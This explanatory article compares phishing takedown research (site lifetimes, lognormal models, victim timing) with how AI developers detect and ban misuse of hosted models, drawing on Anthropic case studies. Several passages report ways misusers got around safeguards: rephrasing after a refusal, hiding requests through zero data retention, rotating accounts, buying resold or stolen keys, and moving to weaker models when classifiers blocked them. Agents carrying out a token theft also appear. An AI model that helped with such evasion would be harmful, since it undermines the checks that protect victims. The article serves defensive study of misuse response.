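# What phishing takedown research teaches about responding to misuse of deployed AI models

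## Who responds to phishing and who responds to AI misuse

Phishing is online fraud in which a criminal imitates a trusted organisation, such as a bank or an email provider, to obtain passwords, card numbers or other personal data. Most large attacks use a message to bring people to a phishing site, a web page that copies the look of the organisation's own. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counted 1,069,681 attacks between April and June 2026 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). APWG counts each phishing site as one attack, however many different links lead to it.

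Banks and other impersonated organisations respond largely by getting the sites removed, and since the mid-2000s researchers have measured how fast that happens and how much it helps. Companies that develop AI models now have a similar job. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains a model and runs it on its own or a partner's machines, and customers reach this hosted model over the internet. Some of them use it for fraud, hacking, propaganda or other harm that the developer's rules forbid. The developer has to find these people, stop them, and tell others who are at risk or who can help. (With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer has no access to withdraw.)

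### One phishing attack, from setup to removal

To steal the online banking passwords of a bank's customers, a criminal can set up a fake login page. The page needs a host, the company whose machines serve a website, and usually a domain name, which a registrar sells. The criminal can break into another website and hide the page there, or buy a name that resembles the bank's and point it at rented or free web space. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) reported that most phishing pages were on hacked machines, often behind a neglected blog or message board. Most of the domains that defenders report now are names criminals bought. *Phishing Activity* (Cybercrime Information Center, 2026), which pools several lists of known phishing sites, classes 914,576 of the 1,129,248 domains reported from May to July 2026 as malicious registrations, about 81%.

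*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the market in phishing kits, ready-made packages that let a buyer set up a convincing site without technical knowledge. Some kits also include tools for breaking into a web server, so the criminal pays nothing for hosting.

The criminal then sends out the link in bulk, usually by email. The recipient's mail provider gets the first chance to intervene. Its filter looks for features common to phishing messages and checks each link against a blocklist of known bad addresses. Criminals vary the link between messages so that it won't match any address on the list.

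If the message gets through and the recipient clicks the link, any major browser will check the address with a detection service, such as Google Safe Browsing, and show a prominent warning if the service judges the page harmful. A visitor who sees no warning finds an accurate copy of the bank's login page and fills it in. The site typically sends the details to a webmail account, where the criminal discards the obvious junk and uses or sells the rest. Moore and Clayton described specialist "cashiers" who bought the details and emptied the accounts, sometimes through a "mule", a recruit who passes on payments for a commission.

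The bank can still limit the loss by resetting the password or stopping the transfer. Oest and colleagues worked with a large financial company that could recognise some of its customers among the visitors to phishing pages, and they secured those customers' accounts.

The page goes offline when the host or the registrar acts, or when the criminal has finished with it. The bank may ask for its removal, as may a takedown company that the bank pays to find such sites and pursue their removal, or volunteers, many of whom worked at internet providers in 2007. Police pursue the people behind the page, who can put up another one during the investigation. Warnings, thefts and removal often overlap, though ideally the browser warning is in place before the first victim arrives.

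### Takedown and blocklisting

Blocking a phishing page and taking it down usually start from the same report. Somebody checks that the page is fraudulent, adds its address to the blocklists, and sends a takedown request to a company that can remove it.

A browser maker or mail provider can blocklist a phishing site without anyone's permission, but the site stays up, and only people whose software consults that list are protected. Takedown makes the site unreachable for everyone, but it depends on another company, either the host, which can delete the pages or disconnect the machine, or the registrar, which can suspend the domain name. Moore and Clayton observed that some internet providers removed phishing sites immediately while others were slow. The response also varied with the country and with the competence and language skills of whoever was asking.

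Which company to ask depends on how the criminal got the site. According to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Terminology*, if the criminal registered the domain, investigators go to the registrar or another company that can stop the name from working. If the site was hacked, they ask whoever administers the machine to remove the phishing pages, because suspending the name would further harm the owner, who was already hacked. A registrar can only suspend the whole domain. In *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, its notes on a 2026 meeting of the body that coordinates domain names, the registrar EuroDNS complained that suspension also cuts off email and every other service on the domain. Blocklist operators can be more selective, listing a single address on a hacked site, or a whole domain when nothing on it is legitimate.

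Some companies in the chain can't remove the page. Cloudflare relays traffic for millions of websites to speed them up and shield them from attack, so investigators see its network address where they would expect the host's. It stores very little of what it relays. In *Our approach to abuse*, Cloudflare says it forwards complaints about such sites to the site's operator and the real host, and gives the host the address of the machine that holds the page. This situation is common in phishing. Cloudflare ranked first in APWG's breakdown of phishing sites by hosting provider for the second quarter of 2026, with 34%.

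Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses both takedown and blocking. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence* says its takedown service finds malicious sites and notifies the host or owner. The service works with the security company Netcraft, and its findings also go to a programme called Share and Defend. Organisations that join can block the sites for their own customers, and Computer Weekly reports that they choose which ones to block.

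### One case of AI misuse

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the steps of its response on its *Threat Intelligence* page: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and, where relevant, share what it has learned. A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates each step. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station containing pro-Russian and anti-French talking points.

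Anthropic learned of the misuse through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. In other cases, Anthropic's own tools detect the misuse.

*Investigate.* Anthropic's staff reviewed the account's activity. Besides scripts and posts, they found employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, a scheme for scoring and dismissing journalists, and forged government documents. Claude had refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user then switched to claims from anonymous sources.

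Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which analysts believe came under the control of Russian foreign intelligence in late 2023. The outside group's reporting independently confirmed who the people were.

*Disrupt.* Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it from its service.

*Strengthen.* It built automated detections from the operation's patterns of behaviour to catch similar operations later. Publishing the case study was also a form of sharing.

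Few cases can get this much attention. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), or roughly 63,000 a day. At that rate, software must make or prepare most of the decisions. Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. It can also warn or suspend a user without permanently closing the account.

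### Accounts, keys and other companies' apps

The simplest way to use a hosted model is to open an account and type into the developer's website or app. Businesses and programmers more often connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Each request carries an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests in that customer's name and at their expense. Anthropic describes one politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing their requests with those of the keys' owners.

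Other companies use the API to build their own products. Their apps send the model what users type, along with standing instructions, called a system prompt, that set the model's role. Users may not know which model they are talking to, or that they are talking to a model at all.

In 2026, Anthropic disrupted a dating-app fraud run by a studio in China. The studio built more than 20 apps, advertised them as fully human, and filled them with invented people whose messages Claude wrote. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for the video calls that Claude could not make. Its system prompt resembled that of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single conversation.

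The studio got much of its access through resellers, who open accounts in bulk or collect stolen keys and then sell access to them. As a result, many people can be using the same account, and an operation can be spread across several. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the studio. It also gave details to other AI developers, whose models had handled images and suggested replies for the hired workers, and to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

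### Correspondences and differences

A real-time refusal happens when the model declines a request or a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers) blocks it. The account stays open and the user can try again, as the Bangui user did.

| Phishing | AI misuse | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing site | Abusive account | The unit that defenders find, count and close |
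| Host | Developer | Runs the machines and can withdraw the service |
| Blocklist | Real-time refusal | Stops a visit or a request and leaves the site or account in place |
| Takedown | Ban | Closes the site or account itself |
| Hacked website | Stolen API key | Belongs to an innocent owner, whom a blunt response also hurts |

There are also three structural differences.

Anyone can visit a phishing site, but only the developer of an AI model can see users' conversations with it. Moore and Clayton, working from a university, checked twice an hour whether each phishing site in their database was still up. Many phishing sites now use cloaking, which means they try to recognise security scanners and show them a harmless page, but they have to stay open to the public to catch anyone. All Eyes on Wagner could study the radio station and the people around it, but only Anthropic could see the prompts.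 Even the developer cannot see everything, because some services operate under zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no record of the content. One platform that Anthropic investigated used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic also cannot follow a propaganda campaign from its own records once the material has left Claude, so it then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms.

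Taking down a phishing site requires the right hosting network or registrar to act, and the reports that the Cybercrime Information Center collected for May to July 2026 involved 2,870 hosting networks and 2,763 registrars. A developer, by contrast, controls access to the model it hosts, so Anthropic can ban a Claude account without anyone else's agreement. But it controls only its own models, so it had to contact other developers about the dating apps.

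Finally, nobody can take back what a model has already given a user. Taking down a phishing site stops it from collecting more passwords, and the bank can reset the ones already stolen. Banning an AI account only prevents new requests. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work but did not affect the finished system, which runs on local machines with local AI models.

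## How long abuse stays active and how to measure it

How much a takedown or a ban achieves depends on how long the site or account was active first. Researchers call that period its lifetime. They count it from some starting event, such as the first report of a phishing site, to the moment the site stops working. Different starting and stopping points give wildly different answers. For scam domains sent by text message, published medians range from about half an hour to 118 days. (Half of all cases last longer than the median and half last less.)

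### Counting from the first report

Moore and Clayton used reports from PhishTank, a public database of suspected phishing sites that volunteers check. They measured each site's lifetime from when PhishTank first learned of it until their half-hourly checks found the page gone. From 15,030 reports over eight weeks in early 2007, they identified 1,695 separate sites that were still up at the first visit, excluding those of one large gang known as rock-phish. The mean lifetime was 62 hours and the median was 20 hours. Within a day of the report, 57% of the sites were gone, but 28% lasted more than two days, and one stayed up for over seventeen weeks.

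Many of the other reports were duplicates. Moore and Clayton left out sites that were already gone by the time PhishTank's volunteers confirmed them, because they couldn't tell a removed phishing site from a mistyped address. Leaving out these fast removals raises the average lifetime, but measuring from the time of the report lowers it, since a site may have been collecting passwords for hours before anyone reported it. We can't tell from the data which effect was larger.

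Deciding when a site has gone also takes some care. A server can fail for an hour and then recover, so Moore and Clayton kept retrying for at least 48 hours after a timeout. They accepted a "page not found" error as final. They also counted a site as removed if its page changed, because the phishing pages they saw never did, and generic advertising sometimes appeared where a phishing page had been.

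In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a far larger scale, tracking 286,237 phishing addresses shared among APWG members over five months. Their software visited each address every 30 minutes, using a browser set up to avoid being recognised as a scanner. They measured each site's lifetime from when APWG listed the address until three visits in a row had failed. The mean lifetime was 54 hours and the median was 5.5 hours. The longest-lived site, an imitation of Microsoft, lasted 38 days. About 3% of the sites came back after the three failures, so even this rule underestimated some lifetimes.

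The 2007 rule about changed pages would no longer work. Lee and colleagues compared screenshots and found that many sites changed their appearance while they were up. Sites that changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for sites that changed once. They conclude that altering a page helps it escape detection. This may be true, but part of the pattern comes from how often the sites were checked. With one visit every half-hour, a site had to stay up for more than two days before 100 changes could be recorded.

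The later median is about a quarter of the 2007 one, but this doesn't show that defenders now remove sites faster. The two studies took their reports from different lists, and Moore and Clayton merged reports that involved the same domain and the same bank within two days, whereas Lee and colleagues counted individual addresses. Criminals may also be abandoning their addresses sooner. One campaign against Instagram users changed the destination of its links nine times in 24 hours.

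When a phishing page disappears, an outside observer often can't tell who removed it. Lee and colleagues studied how 90,356 phishing domains targeting the ten most imitated brands stopped working. In 67% of cases, the domain name no longer pointed to any server. A registrar may have suspended it, or the criminal may have dropped it. In another 27%, the page itself was missing, and the researchers think criminals deleted some of those pages themselves.

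The mean has changed much less than the median, from 62 hours to 54, and the newer figure is somewhat uncertain. Lee and colleagues report a mean of 56 hours for sites that Google Safe Browsing listed and 36 hours for sites that it didn't. Since it listed only 18% of the sites, the overall mean should be about 40 hours, not 54.

Neither study captures the time before the first report. Lee and colleagues expect this to have a negligible effect on their conclusions, but the median is only 5.5 hours, so another five or six hours of unnoticed activity would about double it.

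### Counting from registration

Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, started counting much earlier, on the day someone registered the domain. They collected 690,502 phishing domains from blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024 and found registration dates for about three-quarters of them. Domains that criminals had registered themselves took a median of 16.3 days and a mean of 206 days to reach a blocklist.

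These figures include any time a domain sat unused. A criminal can buy a domain and leave it idle for weeks before putting a phishing page on it, so 16.3 days is an upper limit on how long a typical site was active before anyone listed it. Differences between brands also suggest that the figures include idle time. Domains that imitated the US Postal Service (USPS) reached a blocklist after a median of 1.4 days, and those that imitated Microsoft after 440 days. It seems unlikely that half of the fake Microsoft pages were active for more than a year without anyone noticing.

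For hacked websites the median was 86 days, which is even harder to interpret because it was counted from when the legitimate owner bought the domain name. The group also probably includes some domains that belonged to criminals, because Lim and colleagues classed a domain as hacked unless it contained a brand name or a misspelling of one, looked random, or was part of a bulk purchase. Of the supposedly hacked domains that imitated USPS, 45% ended in .top, a cheap ending that criminals favour.

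After detection, domains stayed registered for another 11.5 days on average. Lim and colleagues describe them as still accessible, but they measured when the name dropped out of the registry's published files. The host may have deleted the phishing page long before then. The pages that Lee and colleagues tracked lasted an average of 54 hours, or perhaps 40, after listing.

Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) give an even longer estimate in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*. They obtained 1.35 million reports that British mobile customers had sent to 7726, a number for reporting suspicious texts and calls. The scam messages among them led to 5,854 domains with a median life of 118 days. They measured each domain's life up to its last entry in passive DNS, a historical log of the machines that each domain name has pointed to. A name can keep pointing to a machine after the scam page has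 gone, and scammers can reuse it. They have probably let uk-delivery.com, which first appeared in 2014, lapse and registered it again more than once.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of text-message scams by Nahapetyan and colleagues, which found a median of 0.53 hours. The Agarwal figure is more than 5,000 times as long. Scammers' habits and takedown speed vary, but hardly by that much, so most of the gap must come from differences in what the researchers counted.

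| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, 2007 | Report to PhishTank | Page missing or changed | 20 hours |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Listing by APWG | Three failed visits in a row | 5.5 hours |
| Lim and colleagues, 2025 (criminals' own domains) | Registration of the domain | Arrival on a blocklist | 16.3 days |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2025 (text-message scams) | First sighting of the domain | Last passive DNS entry | 118 days |

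### Which cases get into the sample

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how long the phone numbers that sent the scam texts stayed active, by checking every week whether each number still worked. Numbers used in the "Hi Mum" scam, in which the sender poses as the victim's child with a new phone and asks for money, lasted a median of 29 days. Earlier research on the same scam had found 14 days. Agarwal and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier sample came from messages that an operator's filters had blocked, while theirs came from messages that had got past the filters and reached people. If so, a defender who measures only the abuse that its own filters catch will underestimate how long the rest lasts.

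Lifetimes are also hard to measure because some numbers were still working when the study ended. Leaving these numbers out would discard many of the longest lifetimes, and treating the final check as the end would underestimate how long they lasted. Agarwal and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics that calculates survival one period at a time. If 10% of numbers stop working in the first week and 20% of the remainder stop in the second, the share that survives both weeks is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A number that researchers can follow for only one week counts towards the first week's figure but is left out of later ones.

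### Why the mean is so much longer than the median

In both studies that followed individual pages, a minority of very long-lived sites pulled the mean lifetime far above the median. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes in their data fitted a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. If the median of such a distribution is 20 hours, a site is as likely to last more than four times as long (80 hours) as less than a quarter as long (5 hours).

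Two numbers define the curve. One is μ, the average of the natural logarithm of the lifetime, and the other is σ, which measures how widely the logarithms spread. For the 2007 sites, with lifetimes in hours, Moore and Clayton estimated μ at 3.011 and σ at 1.467. Standard formulas then give:

- median = e^μ = e^3.011 ≈ 20 hours
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^4.087 ≈ 60 hours

The observed figures were 20 and 62. The fitted curve differed from the data by at most about three percentage points, which could easily happen by chance in a sample of this size. Among 1,695 sites, the curve predicts an expected 0.6 sites lasting seventeen weeks or more, so the one that lasted that long isn't an anomaly.

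Moore and Clayton suggested that removal times follow a lognormal distribution because a takedown depends on a series of independent preconditions. Somebody has to detect the site, and removal also depends on whether the host is used to removing phishing pages and whether the bank has a working relationship with the police in the country involved. They compared this with software failures, which also follow a lognormal distribution, because a bug may cause trouble only when many conditions all hold.

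A made-up example shows how this could work. A site's lifetime starts at 20 hours, and five independent circumstances each either double or halve it, with equal odds. The site lasts under 40 minutes if all five halve it and 640 hours if all five double it, each of which happens once in 32 cases. Half of the sites last less than 20 hours and half last more, but the mean is 61 hours, almost exactly the mean Moore and Clayton observed.

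The example depends on circumstances that multiply the delay. Delays that follow one another, such as a day in one queue and two days in the next, add up, and the sum of many independent delays tends towards an ordinary bell curve. The explanation therefore holds only if each obstacle stretches the whole process in proportion, which Moore and Clayton did not test. A mixture of fast and slow hosts could also produce a long tail. Moore and Clayton did find the same kind of curve for the rock-phish gang's domains and machines, even though different companies were responsible for removing each. That suggests the shape doesn't depend on one kind of company.

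### What a good median can hide

On the 2007 curve, the 28% of phishing sites that outlast 48 hours account for 81% of the exposure, measured as the total hours that all sites were live. The natural logarithm of 48 is 3.871, which is 0.586 standard deviations above μ, and 28% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Moore and Clayton observed the same share of sites lasting that long. To calculate these sites' share of the live hours, the formula shifts the bell curve up by σ², because longer-lived sites contribute more hours each.

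Suppose defenders sped up the easy cases, so that every site that currently disappears within two days came down within an hour. The median would fall from 20 hours to less than one, but total live hours would fall by less than a fifth. If defenders instead handled the easy cases at their current speed and made sure that no site lasted beyond 48 hours, the median wouldn't change, but total live hours would fall by 59%.

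The newer data are even more skewed. Half of the sites that Lee and colleagues tracked lasted 5.5 hours or less. Whatever the shape of the distribution, those sites accounted for at most about 5% of the total live hours, or 7% if the true mean lifetime was closer to 40 hours than 54.

Evri, a British parcel company, is a good example of how misleading a median can be. Of the ten most imitated brands in the data, Evri had the shortest median time that fake sites stayed up, at 1.7 hours, but the longest mean, at 74 hours.

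The number of hours a phishing site stays live is only a rough guide to harm, because victims don't arrive at a steady rate. An hour soon after the criminal sends out the link may matter far more than an hour two weeks later. Still, a company that publishes only its median response time doesn't show how long the longest cases lasted.

### What Anthropic has published about duration

Anthropic's count of 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 doesn't show how long those accounts had been active. The case studies in its September 2026 report contain some information about timing. They describe operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that range from hacking and fraud to weapons and biology. Anthropic chose them as notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate a typical lifetime. The selection could make lifetimes look longer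 than they usually are, because a long operation leaves more to investigate and write about, or shorter, because a company may like to publish the cases it caught early.

None of the case studies gives the full time from first misuse to detection, but some give part of it. The politically motivated hacker used stolen keys for a month, and another group used one stolen key for about three weeks. A researcher who planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic discovered the activity in May 2026.

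In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The company investigated and banned all the associated accounts that same month, so the response took at most a month. It is unclear how long the people behind the request had already been using Claude.

The starting point also matters when measuring how long AI misuse lasts. A group of Russian freelancers opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began developing software for attack drones only in mid-May. Anthropic doesn't say when it banned them, but its report covers disruptions up to August, so the project can have lasted three and a half months at most. Counting from when the accounts were opened would add months of activity that broke no rule against weapons work, much as counting from a domain's registration adds the time it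 sat idle. Eight of the group's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work.

Other dates give only a minimum for how long the abuse lasted. A network of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, was using Claude to write and rewrite its articles. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on September 11, 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. That may be the date Anthropic noticed the coordination or only the date the articles appeared. Either way, the network was publishing by then, and Anthropic disrupted it no earlier than December, so it ran for at least eleven weeks. Anthropic still calls the disruption early because the sites had not yet attracted a real audience.

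Most of the remaining periods in the report are observation windows, so the activity could have started earlier or continued later. For example, Anthropic counted the dating-app studio's fake personas over two weeks in April and requests from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

A few time periods describe how quickly an attack progressed. One criminal group went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would have been quick by phishing takedown standards but too late for that victim.

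### Figures a developer could publish

A developer can measure some things that phishing researchers can't. They usually learn of a phishing site when somebody reports it, and have to guess what happened before. A developer that identifies an abusive account can search its own records for the first misuse, if it has kept them. It also knows exactly when and why it closed the account.

| Figure | How to calculate it |
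|---|---|
| First misuse to detection | Time from the earliest request that broke the rules to the first automated alert or outside report that the developer went on to confirm |
| Detection to action | Time from that alert or report to the ban or other measure that stopped the misuse |
| 90th percentile | The time within which the developer dealt with 90% of cases, given for both of the periods above |
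| Share found by outsiders | The percentage of confirmed cases that began with a tip from someone outside the company |

The time from the start of misuse to its detection and the time from detection to action need to be measured separately. A developer could act within minutes of every alert even if the misuse had continued for months before the alert came. The definition of detection also matters, because if the clock starts only when an employee confirms the misuse, the statistics omit the time an alert spends in a queue.

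The 90th percentile reflects the long-lived sites that the median misses. On the 2007 phishing curve it is about 133 hours, or five and a half days, and the 10% of sites that last longer account for 57% of all live hours. Outsiders can also use it with the median to estimate the whole curve, if they assume the curve is lognormal. In that case, σ is ln(90th percentile / median) / 1.28, and the mean can be calculated from the median and σ.

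The proportion of abuse cases found through outside tips is a rough sign of how much a developer's own detection misses. Outside tips revealed two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its platform. The proportion means little for nine hand-picked cases. It would be more informative for all confirmed cases, although it also depends on how many outsiders are looking for abuse and how easily they can contact the developer.

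Developers would have to decide what counts as one case. Anthropic reported that a man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. If each account counted as a separate case, his operation could look like 29 short incidents, each ending in a quick ban. Counting them together would make it one case lasting from the first misuse on any of the accounts to the last. Phishing researchers face the same choice when one criminal puts up several addresses for the same fake page.

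Each type of misuse should have its own median for how long cases stay active. If software closes large numbers of fake accounts soon after they open, a combined median will be close to zero, however long the accounts used for fraud and hacking stay active.

Even good figures cover only the abuse that a developer eventually finds. A developer that gets better at uncovering long-hidden operations will add long lifetimes to its statistics and appear to get worse. Readers would need an estimate of coverage, the share of abusive accounts that the developer ever catches, to tell this apart from a real slowdown.

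A developer could estimate how long abuse stays active without reconstructing the history of millions of accounts. It could draw a random sample from the accounts it closed for a given type of misuse and have reviewers date the first violation in each. If lifetimes varied as much as they did for phishing sites in 2007, a sample of 400 would usually give a median within about 20% of the true value. The estimate of the 90th percentile would be less precise.

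## How much harm happens before anyone responds

A phishing site that stays up for a month can collect most of its passwords on the first day. Removing it after that day would cut its lifetime by 97% but protect very few people.

A response that ends the abuse prevents the harm that would have come after it. If H(t) is the total harm by time t when nobody steps in, and H(∞) is the eventual total, then a response at time t prevents H(∞) − H(t). The harm curve is the graph of H(t). Suppose two phishing sites would each catch 100 people over ten days. The first would catch ten people a day, and the second would catch 90 on the first day and ten over the next nine. Taking both sites down after 24 hours would save 90 people from the first site and ten from the second.

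Moore, Clayton and Stern (2009), in *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, found that one type of attack's share of time online differed greatly from its share of likely harm. They took the phishing sites that first appeared in the last week of September 2008 and looked for the emails advertising them in a spam collection from the security company IronPort. Some attacks used fast-flux, in which a domain keeps switching between hacked machines that relay the page, so removing any one machine achieves little. Fast-flux attacks made up 3% of the sites and 32% of the hours online, but 68% of the spam. Spam is only a proxy for harm, but it is probably a better one than hours online, because people rarely come across a phishing site by chance.

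### Counting victims in 2007

Moore and Clayton estimated how many people a typical phishing site caught. Criminals often put their pages on hacked web servers that ran Webalizer, a program that publishes daily visitor statistics. Phishing sites generally show a thank-you page after someone submits the form, so the number of visitors to that page is a rough count of those who typed something in. They found Webalizer on more than 2,500 sites, but could get a usable day-by-day count from only twenty. On average, 21 people reached the thank-you page on the day somebody reported the site, and another 15 the next day.

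Some people who fill in a phishing form enter fake details, so they aren't victims. Moore and Clayton read 414 responses that criminals had left in accessible files on a few sites, and slightly more than half were obvious fakes. They therefore halved the 36 responses from the first two days to estimate that a site removed within a day of being reported would have 18 victims. Each further day added about 8 victims, so a site that lasted for the mean lifetime of about 61 hours would catch about 30 people.

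They then estimated the money lost. They had confirmed 1,438 sites imitating banks in eight weeks, or 9,347 a year. With 30 victims per site and the research firm Gartner's figure of $572 lost per victim, the annual loss came to $160.4 million. They had no visitor figures for the rock-phish gang's sites, so they assumed the gang stole at least as much as all the ordinary phishers together and doubled the estimate to at least $320 million.

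Moore and Clayton called their inputs "rather fuzzy", and the victim count is the weakest of them. It comes from only twenty sites, and the daily average jumped from 5 responses on the second day after the report to 25 on the third. They left out one site with incomplete data that had received more than 500 responses in a single day. Including it would have raised that day's average by more than 20 responses, about as much as the first-day figure. The count also starts on the day of the report, so it misses anyone who filled in the form earlier. Gartner's own estimate of the total loss was $2 billion, about six times theirs, though it included losses from personal data that criminals had stolen in other ways.

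Even so, the estimate gives a rough idea of how much harm faster takedowns could prevent. If every site had come down within a day of the report, a site that caught 30 people would have caught 18 instead, so most of the victims would still have lost their details.

### Watching victims arrive

Oest and colleagues could follow victims on a far larger scale because many phishing pages load images, fonts or scripts directly from the website of the company they imitate. When somebody opens such a page, their browser requests these files from the real company's website, and the request can include the phishing page's address. If the visitor has used the real website before, the request may also carry a cookie that identifies their account. Some phishing pages leave a similar trace by sending visitors to the real website after they fill in the form. The financial company in the study could therefore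 see visits to phishing pages on servers it did not control.

The researchers searched a year of these records, from October 2018 to September 2019, for addresses that matched known phishing sites. After removing errors, they had 19.4 million events from 404,628 phishing addresses. Automated scanners caused 19% of the events, and customers the company recognised caused 25%. The other 56% came from visitors the company couldn't link to an account, some of them probably criminals testing their own pages.

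The study counted 4.8 million events from recognised customers, which its abstract calls victims. One customer could cause several events, and the company did not let the researchers publish the number of customers. Many of these customers probably closed the phishing page without typing anything. At least 7.42% of the recognised customers later had a fraudulent transaction on their account.

Oest and colleagues measured when victims arrived at each phishing page relative to its detection, meaning the first time its address appeared on a list of phishing sites. They counted only customers whose accounts were later broken into or defrauded, so nearly everyone counted had probably fallen for the page. On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before detection and the last one 12 hours and 26 minutes after it, a span of about 21 hours.

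Browser warnings began to work within an hour of detection. By the end of the second hour, the attacks were less than half as effective as they had been just before detection. The warnings took about seven hours to reach full effect.

The study reports that 37.73% of victim traffic came after detection and 62.73% came before. (These add up to slightly more than 100%, so one of them is probably an error.) Blocking every page in every browser at the moment of detection would have prevented at most 37.73% of the visits in this sample. To prevent the rest, defenders would have had to find the sites sooner or stop the emails from reaching people.

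The visits after detection happened even though browsers were already showing warnings and hosts were already removing pages. Without those responses there would have been more visits, though nobody knows how many. So 37.73% is the most that defenders could have gained by reacting faster once they had detected a site, not the total value of what they did after detection.

The average attack may not matter much. When Oest and colleagues grouped the addresses by domain, the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13% of the visits by recognised customers. These attacks followed very different timetables, as four of the ten largest show.

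| Where the criminals put the pages | Dates in 2019 | Days active | Visits by recognised customers | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked website | January 6 to September 22 | 259 | 145,306 | 560 |
| Free web address | July 20 to September 14 | 56 | 102,601 | 1,847 |
| Domain the criminals registered | January 11 to 15 | 4 | 82,636 | 20,487 |
| Free web address | January 7 | 1 | 49,627 | 49,627 |

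A takedown the next morning would have come too late to stop the one-day attack, but a takedown after a week would have prevented 97% of the visits to the 259-day attack, if visitors came at a steady rate. The criminals kept such campaigns going by moving to new addresses on the same server whenever browsers began to block the old ones. The 21-hour average is for individual addresses, so it is a poor guide to how long defenders had to act against some of the most harmful operations.

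The study also covers only one company and only about 39% of the known phishing host names that imitated it. These records don't capture criminals who copy all the images to the fake site and never send visitors to the real one.

### Late takedowns

Moore and colleagues found that 53% of the spam for ordinary phishing sites, meaning those on hacked servers or free web space, went out on the first day of a campaign, compared with 85% for fast-flux attacks. For ordinary sites, 16% of the spam went out more than a day before defenders detected the site, and only 3% went out more than a day after. On their own, these figures suggest that late takedowns are hardly worth the effort.

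But criminals may have stopped sending spam because the sites were gone, so Moore and colleagues looked separately at the sites that were still up. Of those that survived for a week, 35% of the ordinary sites and 75% of the fast-flux ones appeared in new spam before they came down. The few that survived for more than a month appeared in no more spam. A blog post about the research, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (2009), gives higher figures of 75% for all sites that survived a week and about 60% for those that survived a month. The 60% figure contradicts the study, which is the better source because it separates the two kinds of attack.

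New spam shows only that the criminal still hoped to catch people, but there is also some direct evidence of late victims. Moore and Clayton describe a fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority that received a steady stream of responses for a month and a half. Oest and colleagues found that a day after detection, visits to phishing pages were again growing faster than the number of emails, apparently because people were following links in old messages.

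Taking down an old phishing site is therefore worth the effort, but the benefit varies greatly from site to site. Most sites probably deceive nearly all their victims within the first week. A few will go on deceiving people for months, and defenders can't reliably tell which ones from age alone.

### When a ban comes too late

A ban on an AI account prevents harm only if the abuser still needs the model. In phishing, the important moment is when the victim types in a password. AI misuse has two such moments, when the model finishes its part of the work and when somebody gets hurt, and they can be far apart.

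At one extreme, a single answer may be all the help a user needs. A model can also finish substantial work quickly. In a biology case that Anthropic published in September 2026, a reseller's customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including a hypothesis, an experimental design and statistical plans. The proposed research was on the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to disable the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

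A ban the next day would not have affected that document. If an answer is dangerous in itself, the model has to refuse or a classifier has to block it when the user asks. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange linked to the grant application on chikungunya. Partial blocking can also reduce the harm. The researcher who planned bird flu experiments could get help only from the company's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work.

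A computer intrusion takes more than one answer from an AI model, but some are over within hours. Anthropic investigated several groups it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. In one break-in at a business software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, attackers took over a company's cloud systems in three hours. In a third, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

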